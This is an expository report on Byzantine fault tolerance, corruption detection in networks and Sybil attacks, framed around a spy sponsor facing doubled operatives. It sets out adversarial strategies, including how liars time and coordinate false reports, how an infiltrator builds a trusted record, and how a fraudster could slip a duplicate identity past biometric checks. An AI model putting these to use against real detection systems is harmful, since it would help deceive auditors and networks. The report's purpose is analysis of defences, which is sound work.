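Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, suppose that a share b of the reporters are Byzantine. These look at the building for themselves and see as well as the honest ones, but they may then report the opposite of what they think. If they always do so, the chance that a randomly chosen reporter says "yes" is:

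- (1 − b)d + b(1 − d) if the building has guards
- (1 − b)q + b(1 − q) if it has none

The first term in each line comes from the honest reporters and the second from the liars. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2b)(d − q). The reader can learn only from this difference, which falls to zero when b reaches one half. Any set of answers is then equally likely whether or not the building has guards, so the reader might as well ignore the answers and keep its prior belief.

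A smaller group could not close the gap by lying less often. If the liars turn "no" into "yes" with probability u, and "yes" into "no" with probability v, the gap becomes (1 − b(u + v))(d − q), which closes when b equals 1/(u + v). Since u and v are each at most 1, the smallest possible b is one half. Kailkhura and colleagues call this minimum the critical power, and this report's term for it is the blinding fraction.

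For example, suppose that reporters have a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1.

| Share of reporters who invert | Chance of "yes" with guards | Chance of "yes" without guards | Reports needed, compared with no liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.34 | about 9 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.42 | about 39 times |
| 45% | 0.54 | 0.46 | about 160 times |
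| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

The last column applies to large numbers of reports and uses Chernoff information, the rate at which the reader's chance of error shrinks as reports accumulate. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) used this measure to study the same attack. The reader is in serious trouble well before half the operatives are liars, because few sponsors can find 39 times as many.

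With 25 honest reporters, a majority vote would be wrong about once in six million votes. If each of the 25 instead has a 30% chance of being a liar who reports the opposite of what they believe, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time. Adding reporters would still reduce the error, as long as the share of liars stayed at 30%. At 50%, the majority would be right only half the time, no matter how many people reported.

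More accurate observers do not raise the blinding fraction, because d − q only multiplies a gap that is already zero. The liars also don't need to know how accurate anyone is. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, reach a similar conclusion for moving radios that report over unreliable links. They find that the best attack requires no knowledge of the radios' accuracy or of the reader's rule, and that the damage depends mainly on the share of corrupt radios.

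Kailkhura and colleagues assume that the reader knows the share of liars. If it knows only an upper limit, they advise it to plan for that limit, and show that its error will then shrink at least as fast as it would if the share of liars were at the limit. They also assume that honest reporters make their mistakes independently. If they don't, 25 reports may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

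### Liars who know the truth and fabricators who guess

The liars in this model know no more than anyone else, so a liar who is wrong about whether the building is guarded, and reports the opposite of what they believe, ends up telling the truth. A double agent whose controller posted the guards can avoid this mistake, because the controller can tell them the facts.

If such operatives deny the truth every time, the chance of a "yes" is (1 − b)d when there are guards and b + (1 − b)q when there are none. With the same eyesight as before and 30% of the reporters doubled, these chances are 0.63 and 0.37, and the majority of 25 is wrong about 9% of the time. The two chances become equal when about 44% of the reporters are doubled. The blinding fraction is below one half here because honest reporters' mistakes help the liars, who make none of their own. That figure is for a single question, and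 Abrardo and colleagues cite an earlier result that it returns to 50% when the reader can compare answers to a great many questions.

A fabricator who decides each report by coin toss does much less harm. Half of those reports are true, so u and v are both one half, and the gap between the two chances closes only when every reporter is guessing.

| What the corrupt 30% do | Chance of "yes" with guards | Chance of "yes" without guards | Error of a majority of 25 |
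|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.78 | 0.22 | about 0.1% |
| Look, then invert | 0.66 | 0.34 | about 5% |
| Know the truth and deny it | 0.63 | 0.37 | about 9% |

A guesser wastes one report, but a reporter who inverts their report also cancels someone else's honest one. Even if half of the 25 were guessers, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Simulations with a more sophisticated reader show the same pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) simulated a reader with 20 reporters, each of whom misjudged one question in ten and had a 30% chance of being corrupt. The reader considered four questions together and combined the answers optimally. It was wrong about 0.08% of the time when the corrupt reporters answered at random, and 3.5% of the time when they inverted their answers.

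Coordination matters more when a question has many possible answers. Suppose the sponsor asks which of ten buildings the guards are in. Seven doubled operatives can all name the same wrong building, so it takes eight honest answers to outvote them. If seven fabricators pick at random instead, more than three will rarely choose the same building, so four honest answers will usually be enough.

If fabricators instead all choose the most plausible answer, such as "no guards", they do harm only on nights when the building has guards. On those nights they have the same effect as doubled operatives who deny that guards are there, and a majority of 25 is again wrong about 9% of the time. A reader who knows about this habit can largely correct for it by believing there are guards whenever at least eight of the 25 say so, which brings the chance of error below 0.1% whether or not there are guards.

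A clever liar may also prefer to lie in only one direction. Kailkhura and colleagues give an example in which the signal is present nine times out of ten, and sensors have a detection probability of 0.8 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1. An honest "no" is then wrong two times out of three, because it usually comes from a sensor that missed the signal. To make individual reports wrong as often as possible, liars should change every "yes" to "no" and leave every "no" unchanged.

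### What a reader needs when most reporters are corrupt

A reporter who always lies about yes-or-no questions is as useful as one who always tells the truth, as long as the reader knows which is which and can reverse the liar's answers. Consistent liars therefore risk giving the reader accurate information if they are identified, while reporters who guess at random do not.

Abrardo and colleagues treated this as a game in their 2015 simulations. The liars choose how often to invert their answers, and the reader chooses a rule without knowing the liars' choice. When the reader knew that exactly six of the 20 reporters were corrupt, the liars did best by answering at random, which made the reader wrong about 0.04% of the time. Inverting every answer would have exposed them, and a reader who expected this would have been wrong only about 0.0005% of the time.

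With exactly nine liars and ten questions to compare, the liars' best plan was to choose between the two tactics with roughly equal probability. The best reader was still wrong only 0.16% of the time, while a simple majority vote was wrong 28% of the time. Comparing answers across questions can therefore greatly reduce errors, even when almost half of the reporters are corrupt.

Much of this advantage came from knowing the exact number of liars. When each of the 20 reporters instead had a 30% chance of being corrupt, the average number of liars was still six, but the best reader's error rate rose from 0.04% to 3.5%, and the majority vote's rose from 1.7% to 7.3%. Most of the best reader's errors came from the roughly 5% of cases in which ten or more reporters were corrupt, because the reader cannot tell when this has happened.

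Some readers can decide correctly when more than half of the reporters are corrupt, but they need extra information. Suppose that 70% of reporters invert their reports in the example with a detection probability of 0.9. The chance that a given report is "yes" is then 0.34 with guards and 0.66 without. A reader who knows these probabilities can believe the minority. Kailkhura and colleagues derive the best rule for this case, which reverses the usual one.

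The liars can defeat that rule by lying less. If the 70% invert only five answers in every seven, the two chances become equal and the reader learns nothing. Kailkhura and colleagues show that a corrupt majority can always find such a rate. A reader who believes the minority therefore relies on the liars not to adjust how often they lie.

Abrardo and colleagues (2017) describe another method, in which the reader works out how honest reporters should answer on average and discards anyone whose record differs. If the building has guards on 20% of nights, an honest reporter will say "yes" on about 26% of nights, including false alarms, and one who inverts every report will say "yes" on about 74%. Given enough nights, the reader can tell the two groups apart, whichever is larger.

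This stops working when the liars' records have the same statistics as honest ones. If the building has guards on half of all nights, honest reporters and those who invert will both say "yes" half the time. Even if it has guards on only 20% of nights, a doubled operative who knows the truth can say "yes" on about a third of the unguarded nights and never on a guarded one. His reports will also be "yes" 26% of the time, although every "yes" is false. Abrardo and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that the scheme also needs very long records to perform well.

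This is consistent with Kosut and Tong, whose corrupt sensors leave no pattern that reveals them. A reader who faces a corrupt majority needs a reason beyond the reports themselves to believe one group over the other.

### The operative who lies only once

Keeping records helps only if past behaviour helps predict future lies. In the simulations by Abrardo and colleagues, every corrupt reporter inverts its reports with the same probability on every question, so the reader can count how often each reporter contradicts the reader's conclusions, and ignore or discount the worst. Kallas (2025) studies several such schemes in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*. Longer records make the liars easier to identify, so they must weigh the harm they do against the risk of exposure.

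A doubled operative can largely escape this dilemma by telling the truth until one lie matters. Suppose a sponsor has five operatives, two of them doubled, and has asked them fifty questions. The three loyal operatives have each made five honest mistakes, while the doubled ones, who get the truth from their controller, have made none. The fifty-first question is whether the building has guards tonight. The three loyal operatives see the guards and say so, and the two doubled ones say there are none.

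A simple majority vote gives the right answer here, as it should with two liars among five reporters. But a sponsor who gives more weight to operatives with better records gets it wrong. Each loyal operative has been right nine times for every mistake, so if the sponsor treats their reports as independent, the three together count for 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. A perfect record over fifty questions suggests odds of roughly 50 to 1 for each doubled operative, so the two together count for 50 × 50, or 2,500 to 1. The sponsor concludes, at odds of more than three to one, that the building is empty.

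A suspicious sponsor might notice that the pair's records are too good. Someone who is right nine times in ten has only about a 0.5% chance of getting fifty answers right in a row. But the opponent can easily have its operatives make a few harmless mistakes so that their records look just like those of loyal people.

The majority vote protects the sponsor on the night of the lie, as long as the sponsor has not underestimated the number of liars. But the vote does not show which operatives are doubled. Even after the lie, each doubled operative has been wrong once in 51 reports, while each loyal operative has been wrong five times.

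## When reporters are asked to check one another

A sponsor can also ask its operatives about each other. It cannot spot a doubled operative from reports about buildings if those reports have all been true, but a loyal colleague may have noticed something. But the sponsor also has to ask its doubled operatives the same questions, and they can accuse loyal colleagues and vouch for one another.

Mutual checking, in which reporters report on one another's honesty, began as a way to find broken parts in computers. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) expected the next generation of machines to consist of chips that could test each other. Their theory, published in a journal in 1967, is now called the PMC model after their initials. It assumes that a working unit's tests always give the right result, while a faulty unit's tests may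 give any result.

When the model is applied to people, honest members always report correctly whether the people they check are honest. Corrupt members may say anything and can coordinate. The reader knows who checks whom and receives every verdict. At most t members are corrupt.

### Finding every corrupt member

Suppose five operatives, A to E, form a ring in which each checks the next, and at most two are corrupt. A vouches for B, B vouches for C, C accuses D, D accuses E, and E vouches for A.

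D must be corrupt. If D were honest, then C, who accused D, would be corrupt, and so would B, who vouched for C, and A, who vouched for B. That would make three corrupt reporters. But the sponsor can't tell whether E is also corrupt, because only D has checked E.

Preparata and colleagues therefore treat finding at least one faulty unit and finding all of them as different problems. The ring of five solves the first when there are up to two faults, but not the second. They prove that finding all the corrupt members requires two things:

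- The group must have at least 2t + 1 members.
- At least t others must check each member.

The second condition is necessary because, if fewer than t people check E, all of them could be corrupt. Nobody reliable would then have checked E, who could be honest or one more corrupt member within the limit.

The first condition is the same limit of one half that a single reader faces when asking about buildings. Asking the operatives about each other does not raise the limit, because the same symmetry applies. Suppose that A, B and C are honest, D, E and F are corrupt, and each group vouches for its own members and accuses the other three. The verdicts would be the same if D, E and F were honest and A, B and C were corrupt, so the reader cannot tell which group is honest. Any further corrupt members can accuse everybody, which preserves the symmetry.

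In the ring of five, the sponsor can meet both conditions by having each operative check the next two people instead of one, for a total of ten checks. Preparata and colleagues prove that the same pattern works for any group of 2t + 1 members if each checks the next t.

The two conditions are not always enough. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proves that they are enough if no two members check each other. But suppose six operatives, at most two of them corrupt, form two groups of three, and everyone checks the other two in the same group. Both conditions hold. If all three people in one group accuse each other, exactly two of them must be corrupt, but the sponsor cannot tell which one is honest.

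*The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) gives an exact condition, which it credits to Dahbura and Masson. For any two different lists of up to t possible culprits, someone on neither list must check someone who is on only one of them. The group of three doesn't meet this condition for the lists "A and B" and "B and C", because the only people on neither list are in the other group, and they don't check A or C.

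### Finding one honest member

A sponsor needs far fewer checks if it can choose each one after seeing the results of earlier ones. It can look for one honest operative and then have that person check everyone else.

*Backtracking Candidate Elimination* (Chen, 2026) describes a simple way to use mutual checks when more than half of the operatives are honest. The reader takes the operatives one at a time and keeps a group who may all be honest. Each newcomer and one member of the group check each other. If both vouch, the newcomer joins the group. If either accuses the other, at least one of them is corrupt, and the reader drops both. When the group is empty, the next operative starts a new one without a check.

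Every pair that the reader drops contains at least as many corrupt people as honest ones, so honest people are still a majority of those left at the end. An honest person and a corrupt one can never both vouch for each other, so the people left are all of the same type and must therefore all be honest.

For example, suppose that three of seven operatives are corrupt, including the first two in line. The first two vouch for each other and form a group. The third and fourth are honest, and each accuses a different member of the pair, so the reader drops all four. The fifth, who is honest, starts a new group, but the sixth, who is corrupt, causes both of them to be dropped. Only the seventh remains, and must be honest even though nobody has checked them.

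With n members, this takes at most n − 1 checks. For 100 operatives, 49 of them corrupt, the sponsor could find an honest one and classify everyone else with fewer than 200 checks. If it had to choose all the checks in advance, it would need at least 4,900 to be sure of finding every corrupt operative.

The method works only if a majority of members are honest. If nobody is left at the end, there was no honest majority, but somebody may be left even without one. Chen points out that no method can verify the majority, because corrupt members can mimic honest ones. The method also requires that any operative be able to check any other, which few secret organisations would want.

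### Classifying most members with few checks

In a real network, people can usually check only those they already know. In *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks*, Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2020) asked how much a reader can learn from a fixed and fairly sparse set of checks. They wanted to understand corruption in social and economic networks, and an earlier version of the paper mentions government agencies, banks and hospitals.

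They found that a reader who is content to classify most members, rather than all of them, can manage with a fixed number of checks per member, however large the network. The network must be an expander, a sparse network so well connected that no small set of removals breaks it into small pieces. Their proof uses two properties. For some small fraction δ, less than one eighth:

- Any group of up to 2δn members has more neighbours outside the group than it has members.
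- Any group of at least δn members has a link to any group of at least n/4.

Neighbours, people who share a link, check each other. The reader first keeps only the links on which both people vouch for each other, and these links join people into clusters. Everyone in a cluster must be honest or everyone must be corrupt, since an honest person never vouches for a corrupt one.

Honest neighbours always vouch for each other, so honest people end up in different clusters only if no chain of honest neighbours connects them. In an expander, only a few honest people can fall outside the largest honest cluster. If more than δn did, we could sort the honest clusters into two groups of at least δn people each. More than half of the network is honest, so the larger group would have more than n/4 people, and the expander would have a link between the two groups. But the two people on that link would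 be honest neighbours who vouch for each other, so they would already be in the same cluster.

If the number of honest members exceeds half the network by more than δn, this cluster contains more than half of all members, so it can't be corrupt, because the corrupt members are a minority. The reader can then believe everything its members say about their neighbours, which leaves fewer than δn people unclassified.

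If the honest majority is smaller, the corrupt members may form a second cluster about as large as the honest one. The reader must then work out which cluster could belong to an honest majority without contradicting anyone in that majority. Alon and colleagues prove that only one of them can, even if honest members outnumber corrupt ones by just one. However, their method may take exponentially longer as the network grows. They also prove that finding such a majority is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

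For the best expanders, in which each member has d neighbours and d is at least 100, the number of honest members left unclassified is at most 32/d times the number of corrupt members, and the same limit applies to corrupt members left unclassified. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 members are corrupt. With 1,000 neighbours each, at most 128 members of each type remain unclassified. With 100 neighbours each, the limit is 1,280. To guarantee finding all 4,000 corrupt members, at least 4,000 others would have to check each member.

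The number of checks is small only relative to the size of the network. A spy who has to check 100 colleagues knows many other spies, and a network of 100 operatives is too small for this formula to apply.

Some members of a sparse network will always be impossible to classify, because corrupt people can surround an honest one. If everyone who checks a person is corrupt, the reader has no reliable verdict on that person.

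Honest members can sometimes learn more than the reader, because each of them knows that they themselves are honest. They can believe the neighbours they find to be honest, then the neighbours those people find to be honest, and so on. Alon and colleagues show that this can work even when most members are corrupt. In one of the best expanders, where each member has 400 neighbours and only 30% of members are honest, at least two thirds of the honest members could correctly classify at least 90% of the network. A reader outside the network would learn nothing for certain, because they don't know of any honest member to start from.

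### Ten cells joined by go-betweens

In a poorly connected network, the reader may be unable to identify even one honest member with certainty, although nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that removing a fraction ε of the members would break the network into pieces, each with no more than a fraction ε of the members. Alon and colleagues prove that a corrupt share of 2ε can then have this effect. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2018) note in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, the earlier version, that this can happen when 99% of the members are honest.

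For example, suppose a sponsor has 100 operatives. Ninety of them are in ten cells of nine, and everyone in a cell knows everyone else in it. The cells form a ring. The other ten operatives are go-betweens, one for each pair of neighboring cells, and each knows everyone in both. The cells have no other contact with each other.

The opponent controls the ten go-betweens and all nine people in one cell, 19 operatives in total. The go-betweens accuse everyone they know. The members of the corrupt cell vouch for each other and accuse their two go-betweens.

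In each of the nine honest cells, the members truthfully vouch for each other and accuse their two corrupt go-betweens. The sponsor receives the same verdicts from all ten cells, so any of them could be the corrupt one. The sponsor therefore cannot be certain that any particular person is honest, although 81 of the 100 are.

The corrupt cell gains from accusing the corrupt go-betweens, because honest people in its place would accuse them too. A sponsor who assumes that doubled operatives always protect each other would misread these verdicts.

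The theorem is about certainty, but a sponsor can often act on less. If each cell is equally likely to be the corrupt one, a cell member chosen at random has a 90% chance of being honest. The sponsor can also still learn the truth about other things. If people in three different cells have seen the guarded building, the answer that two of the cells give is true, because at most one cell is corrupt.

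But the opponent may have chosen which cell to control. If only one cell can see the building, the opponent would most like to control that one, so the 90% figure no longer applies. Asking all nine members of that cell is no safer than asking one, because they are either all honest or all corrupt.

### The critical number of corrupt members

Sponsors and auditors rarely get to design a network from scratch, so Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019), in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, asked how much corruption a given network can withstand. They define the critical number of a network G, written m(G), as the smallest number of corrupt members who can prevent the reader from identifying even one honest member.

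The critical number, m(G), depends on how easily the network can be broken into small pieces by removing members. Let S(k) be the smallest number of members whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than k members. If the opponent controls those S(k) members and one of the remaining pieces, it can repeat the strategy from the ten cells, so m(G) is at most S(k) + k for every k. Jin and colleagues prove that m(G) is also at least half of the smallest such sum. In the ten-cell network, the smallest sum is 10 + 9 = 19, so the critical number is between 10 and 19.

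They also give a fast method that always finds an honest member if the number of corrupt members is no more than half of m(G). The reader looks for two neighbours who do not both vouch for each other, removes them, and repeats this until no such pair is left. The reader then declares the largest remaining cluster honest.

In the ten-cell network, this works against any nine corrupt operatives. If the reader removes i pairs, at most 9 − i corrupt people remain, because each pair includes at least one. Because S(k) + k is always at least 19, removing 2i people must leave a cluster of at least 19 − 2i. That is always more than 9 − i, so the remaining corrupt people are too few to fill the cluster, and everyone in it must be honest.

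The reader can run this method without knowing m(G) or the number of corrupt members. But to trust the answer, the reader needs reason to believe that the number of corrupt members is low enough. If that number is above half of m(G) but below m(G), a reader who knows the limit can always find an honest member by going through every possible set of culprits. Jin and colleagues conjecture that there is no fast way to do this.

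The opponent has a harder calculation because it must decide whom to corrupt. Jin and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, as is finding one within any fixed multiple of that size, such as twice or ten times. This result assumes the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to find small groups with few links to the rest of a network.

That result barely protects a spy network, because it concerns the hardest cases among large networks. An opponent who sees a plan of ten cells and ten go-betweens can find the weak points without a computer. For networks of any size, Jin and colleagues give a fast method for choosing a sufficient set, and the ratio of its size to that of the smallest such set grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

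### Why secrecy conflicts with mutual checking

Secret organisations often keep their members apart so that a member who is caught or turned can betray only a few others. This practice, called compartmentalization, also removes the links members need to check one another.

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a related trade-off. When a member of a criminal group reveals compromising information to a colleague, the colleague can punish that member for not cooperating, which builds trust. But if the authorities catch the colleague, they catch the member too.

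In their simplest example, the group gains 1 for each member who confides in someone and loses 2 for each member who is caught. Suppose the authorities have a one in four chance of catching each person independently. If Ann confides in Bob, the added risk is that they catch Bob and, through him, Ann, whom they would not otherwise have caught. The expected loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.375. If Ann instead joins a pair who have already confided in each other, catching either of them exposes her, and the expected loss rises to about 0.66. The group therefore does best to divide into pairs. When the authorities are much more likely to catch some members than others, the best structure may be a hierarchy around the one or two people who are hardest to catch.

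*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes models that weigh secrecy against communication. They measure secrecy partly by how much of the network stays hidden after the authorities detect one member. When the risk of detection is low, the best network links every member directly to every other. Under other assumptions, it is either a set of cells or a star around one central person.

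Pairs and stars are almost the worst possible networks for mutual checking, as the critical numbers for 100 operatives show.

| Who knows whom | Critical number |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows anyone but the sponsor | 1 |
| Fifty separate pairs | 2 |
| One organiser knows the other 99, who don't know each other | 2 |
| Ten cells in a ring, with ten go-betweens | 10 to 19 |
| Everyone knows everyone | 50 |

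With fifty pairs, for instance, one corrupt pair can vouch for each other just as the other 49 pairs do.

Who each operative knows matters more than how many people they know. An ordinary operative in the ten-cell network knows ten people, eight in the same cell and two go-betweens. In an expander, each operative might also know ten people, but those ten would be scattered across the network.

Suppose the authorities arrest one cell member, who names everyone they know, and then arrest those people, who do the same. After three rounds, the authorities will have identified 31 of the 100 operatives in the ten-cell network. If each operative instead knew ten others at random, which usually produces a good expander, the authorities would have identified almost everyone. Short chains of acquaintance connect everyone in an expander, so both trustworthy verdicts and arrests spread through it quickly.

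Doubled operatives benefit from these links too. If the opponent controls 19 of the 100 operatives, chosen at random, and everyone knows ten others at random, about 72 of the 81 loyal operatives will be known to at least one doubled colleague. If the operatives worked in pairs, the figure would be about 16. A sponsor who adds links to find traitors therefore exposes more loyal operatives to them, even before the checks have identified anyone.

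### When honest people cannot tell who is corrupt

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that corruption is common in real networks, and that even one certainly honest member is often hard to find. One reason they give is that the model assumes honest members check their neighbours perfectly, but in practice many honest people can't tell whether a neighbour is corrupt.

This problem is especially serious with doubled operatives, who may do their work well and who communicate with the opponent out of their colleagues' sight. Colleagues cannot test one another for secret loyalties the way one chip can test another.

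The methods above assume that an honest person never vouches for a corrupt one, so even a few mistakes can undermine them. Suppose again that 19 of 100 operatives are doubled and that everyone checks ten others at random. About 155 of the 500 links will join a loyal operative to a doubled one. If loyal operatives fail to recognise a doubled colleague 5% of the time, they will wrongly vouch on about eight of those links. The doubled operatives on these eight links can join the honest cluster by vouching in return, and can then vouch for other doubled operatives, so all 19 might get in.

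*Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) considers honest members who give the wrong verdict with a small fixed probability, independently each time the reader asks. The reader can ask the same question several times and believe the most common answer. In a suitable expander with a clear honest majority, the reader can classify almost everyone with a number of questions proportional to n. If the majority is very slim, the number must grow in proportion to n log n.

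People don't make mistakes about their colleagues in this way. A loyal operative who believes a friend's cover story will vouch for the friend every time the sponsor asks. If loyal operatives are no more likely to accuse a doubled colleague than a loyal one, their verdicts contain no information about who is doubled, no matter how well connected the network is or how often the sponsor asks.

Jin and colleagues give other reasons why practice may be worse than the model. The central agency that collects the verdicts may be corrupt or may not hear from everyone, and more than half of the members may be corrupt. Real networks may also have very low critical numbers. Their example is a corrupt president and two legislative bodies that audit only each other, and nobody outside the three can check them.

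Alon and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone could make government agencies audit each other in the pattern of an expander graph, though they think this is more realistic among organisations of roughly equal standing. Their theorem assumes that every member is a separate person, so an opponent who invented members and had them vouch for one another could create a false majority.

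## One opponent posing as many sources

Every limit so far depends on a count of the reporters, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how many there are. A single reader needs most of its reporters to be honest, and generals who must agree need fewer than a third of their group to be traitors.

Suppose a sponsor relies on the majority report from seven named sources and has good reason to believe that at most one person behind the names is corrupt. If each name belonged to a different person, the corrupt one could not outvote the rest. But if the corrupt person writes under four of the names, the seven sources are only four people, and one of them controls the majority. The sponsor can then get the wrong answer even though it was right that at most one person was corrupt.

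Adding reporters may make this worse. More reports help if the share of liars stays the same, but an opponent who can invent reporters has a strong incentive to raise that share.

### Douceur's model

In 2002 Douceur asked whether a computer can protect itself against this attack when it deals with unknown entities on a network. In his model, each entity connects only to a cloud, which broadcasts every message to everyone. Each correct entity presents one identity, and faulty ones try to present several. Douceur leaves out direct links between entities because a computer could already tell from a physical wire that a distinct entity was at the other end.

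No entity has enough computing power to break cryptography, so signatures work. An identity can be just a public key, the published half of a key pair, which anyone can use to check the owner's signatures. Nobody else can sign as that identity, but one entity can make as many key pairs as it likes. The signatures that allowed three generals to survive a traitor can therefore show that two messages came from the same identity, but not that two identities belong to different people.

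A computer can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from strangers it has already accepted. Douceur proved four lemmas about what happens without such an agency.

### Testing strangers directly

Two remote entities can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. For example, the tester can give each identity a different puzzle and accept those that solve theirs in time.

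In Douceur's version, the tester picks a large random number, y, and asks for two other numbers to put before and after it. A hash function scrambles the three together, and the result must end in a certain number of binary zeros. Such numbers can only be found by trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The tester can check an answer with one calculation. The tester could instead test storage by making each identity keep a large file of random data, or test communication by accepting only replies that arrive within a short interval.

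An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities, rounded down (Lemma 1). A puzzle used to test identities has to be easy enough for the weakest member to solve, so a machine ten times as powerful can solve ten of them in the same time. A harder puzzle would shut out the weakest members without changing the relative power of the others.

Under Lemma 2, the tester must test everyone at once. Otherwise one entity can use the same computer to solve one puzzle as Alice, a second as Bob, and so on indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new extracts from a file that each member must store. But this test works only if the file fills most of a member's storage, which leaves little room for useful work.

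For human reporters, the scarce resource is mostly time. Someone who needs an hour to write a weekly report can write five a week under five names. A sponsor could demand more work from each name, but an opponent with a dozen staff has far more time than a loyal operative with a day job.

### Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers

The tester may also accept any newcomer vouched for by q accepted identities. Douceur proves in Lemma 3 that corrupt entities can then add an unlimited number of identities if there are at least q of them, or if their combined resources equal those of q minimal entities plus one more for each corrupt entity.

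Suppose a newcomer needs three existing members to vouch for it, and two corrupt entities together have five times the resources of a minimal member. Each may lose part of an identity to rounding, but together they still have at least three. They can use those three to vouch for any number of others.

Lemma 4 concerns honest members who test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 30 of them, newcomers again need three vouchers, and the only corrupt entity has minimal resources. It can divide the 30 into ten groups of three. It passes the first group's tests as Alice on Monday, the second group's as Bob on Tuesday, and so on until it has ten identities, each with three honest vouchers. Every voucher truthfully reports that the newcomer passed the test. In general, the number of identities is the number of honest members divided by q, the number of vouchers required, and rounded down.

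### How one third becomes one thirtieth

Douceur concludes from this result that a system able to tolerate a share φ of false identities can tolerate only a share φ/g of faulty entities if each faulty entity can present g identities. For example, if a system can tolerate one third of its identities being false, and each faulty entity can present ten identities, the system can tolerate only one thirtieth of its entities being faulty.

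In a group of 300 identities, for example, ten people could hold the 100 false ones. Ten is one thirtieth of 300, but the 300 identities belong to only 210 people, so the corrupt share is one person in 21, and Douceur's rule is slightly cautious. A single reader who relies on a majority is also very vulnerable, since one corrupt person with ten names can tie with ten honest people.

The sponsor can use this rule only if it knows g. If nothing limits how many names a person can have, even the smallest share of corrupt people is unsafe.

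Douceur concludes that a system without an authority needs all its members to have nearly identical resources and to test all identities at the same moment. If members accept newcomers on the word of others, the number vouching for each newcomer must also exceed the number of faulty entities in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

Bazzi and Konjevod, in *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, got around part of this problem by giving each entity a location. Suppose two honest computers, A and B, are some distance apart, and the only corrupt computer is closer to A than to B. It can delay its replies to seem further away, but it can't make a signal travel faster, so none of its identities can pass as being close to B. A reader who gives the same task to ten identities close to A and ten close to B knows that at least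 ten different computers received it, but can't tell which ten.

That is often enough for a reader. But an opponent with machines in several places can pose as a separate source in each. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) argues that a few tens of network positions are enough to defeat a defence based on network location.

### Certification by an authority

An authority that gives each person exactly one identity would solve the problem completely. In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin sorted 90 papers by how they dealt with the attack, and found that about half either recommended certification or stated the problem without solving it. They point out that Douceur never explains how the authority would ensure nobody gets two certificates. In practice, the authority's staff have to check applicants by hand or in person, and find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

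Some systems depend on an authority that their designers didn't recognise as one. Douceur's example is a file-storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central organisation allocates. A proposed privacy feature for newer addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave against false identities, although it had nothing to do with file storage.

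Governments certify identities mainly to establish who someone is. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, looked for a way to give each person exactly one vote online and found government documents unsuitable, because a passport rests on a documented history, which doesn't rule out the same person having another. Ford notes that criminal organisations and spy agencies routinely rely on this. When their members are caught using false identities, it is often because they failed to keep those identities separate.

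Biometrics should detect duplicate identities better, since each person has only one set of irises, but they can still be cheated. India's Aadhaar system has registered the irises and fingerprints of more than a billion people, and it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already in the database. Ford calculates that even if an iris scanner wrongly matches only one pair in 100,000, a new applicant will match about 10,000 strangers. The system therefore has to raise an alarm only when several of a person's irises and fingerprints match the same record. A fraudster could avoid detection by registering a false identity with one real fingerprint and artificial data for the rest, then use the real finger to log in. This requires a corrupt official or a compromised machine, and Ford doubts that biometric systems would withstand an attack by a government spy agency.

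Ford prefers the pseudonym party, which he and a colleague first proposed in 2008. People gather in an enclosed space, the organisers close the doors at a fixed time, and each person receives one anonymous digital token on the way out. Anyone present can film the event and check that the number of tokens matches the number of people. The tokens expire at the next party. If several cities hold parties at the same time, nobody can collect a token in more than one. This meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous testing, and a rich attacker's only advantage over a poor one is the ability to pay other people to attend.

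Idena, a project launched in 2019, tried to hold a similar event online. According to *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of such systems, everyone on the network took a test at the same time, and the system relied on AI being unable to solve it. Idena had validated 4,012 identities by the time of the review, which questioned whether the test would keep working as AI improved.

### Costly tests and proof of work

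Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency open to anyone, avoids the problem by basing influence over the shared record on computing work instead of the number of participants. Participants compete to solve puzzles much like Douceur's, a method called proof of work. Someone who uses a thousand names gains nothing, because the names have to share the same computers. In proof of stake, a less wasteful alternative, influence depends on how much money a participant locks up.

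Both methods assume that no attacker controls too much of the computing power or money. Ford judges that proof of work has generally worked well as security, although most of the computing power now belongs to a few specialists with cheap electricity. He compares its principle to "one dollar, one vote". That is acceptable for a payment system, but a sponsor who weighed reports by what each reporter had spent would give the most weight to whoever had the largest budget, which could easily be the opponent.

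Penalties don't necessarily prevent Sybil attacks. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, study systems whose participants take on extra duties and lose some of their stake if they cheat. An attacker with several identities can use them all in an attack, or keep some out of it. Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule can prevent both strategies.

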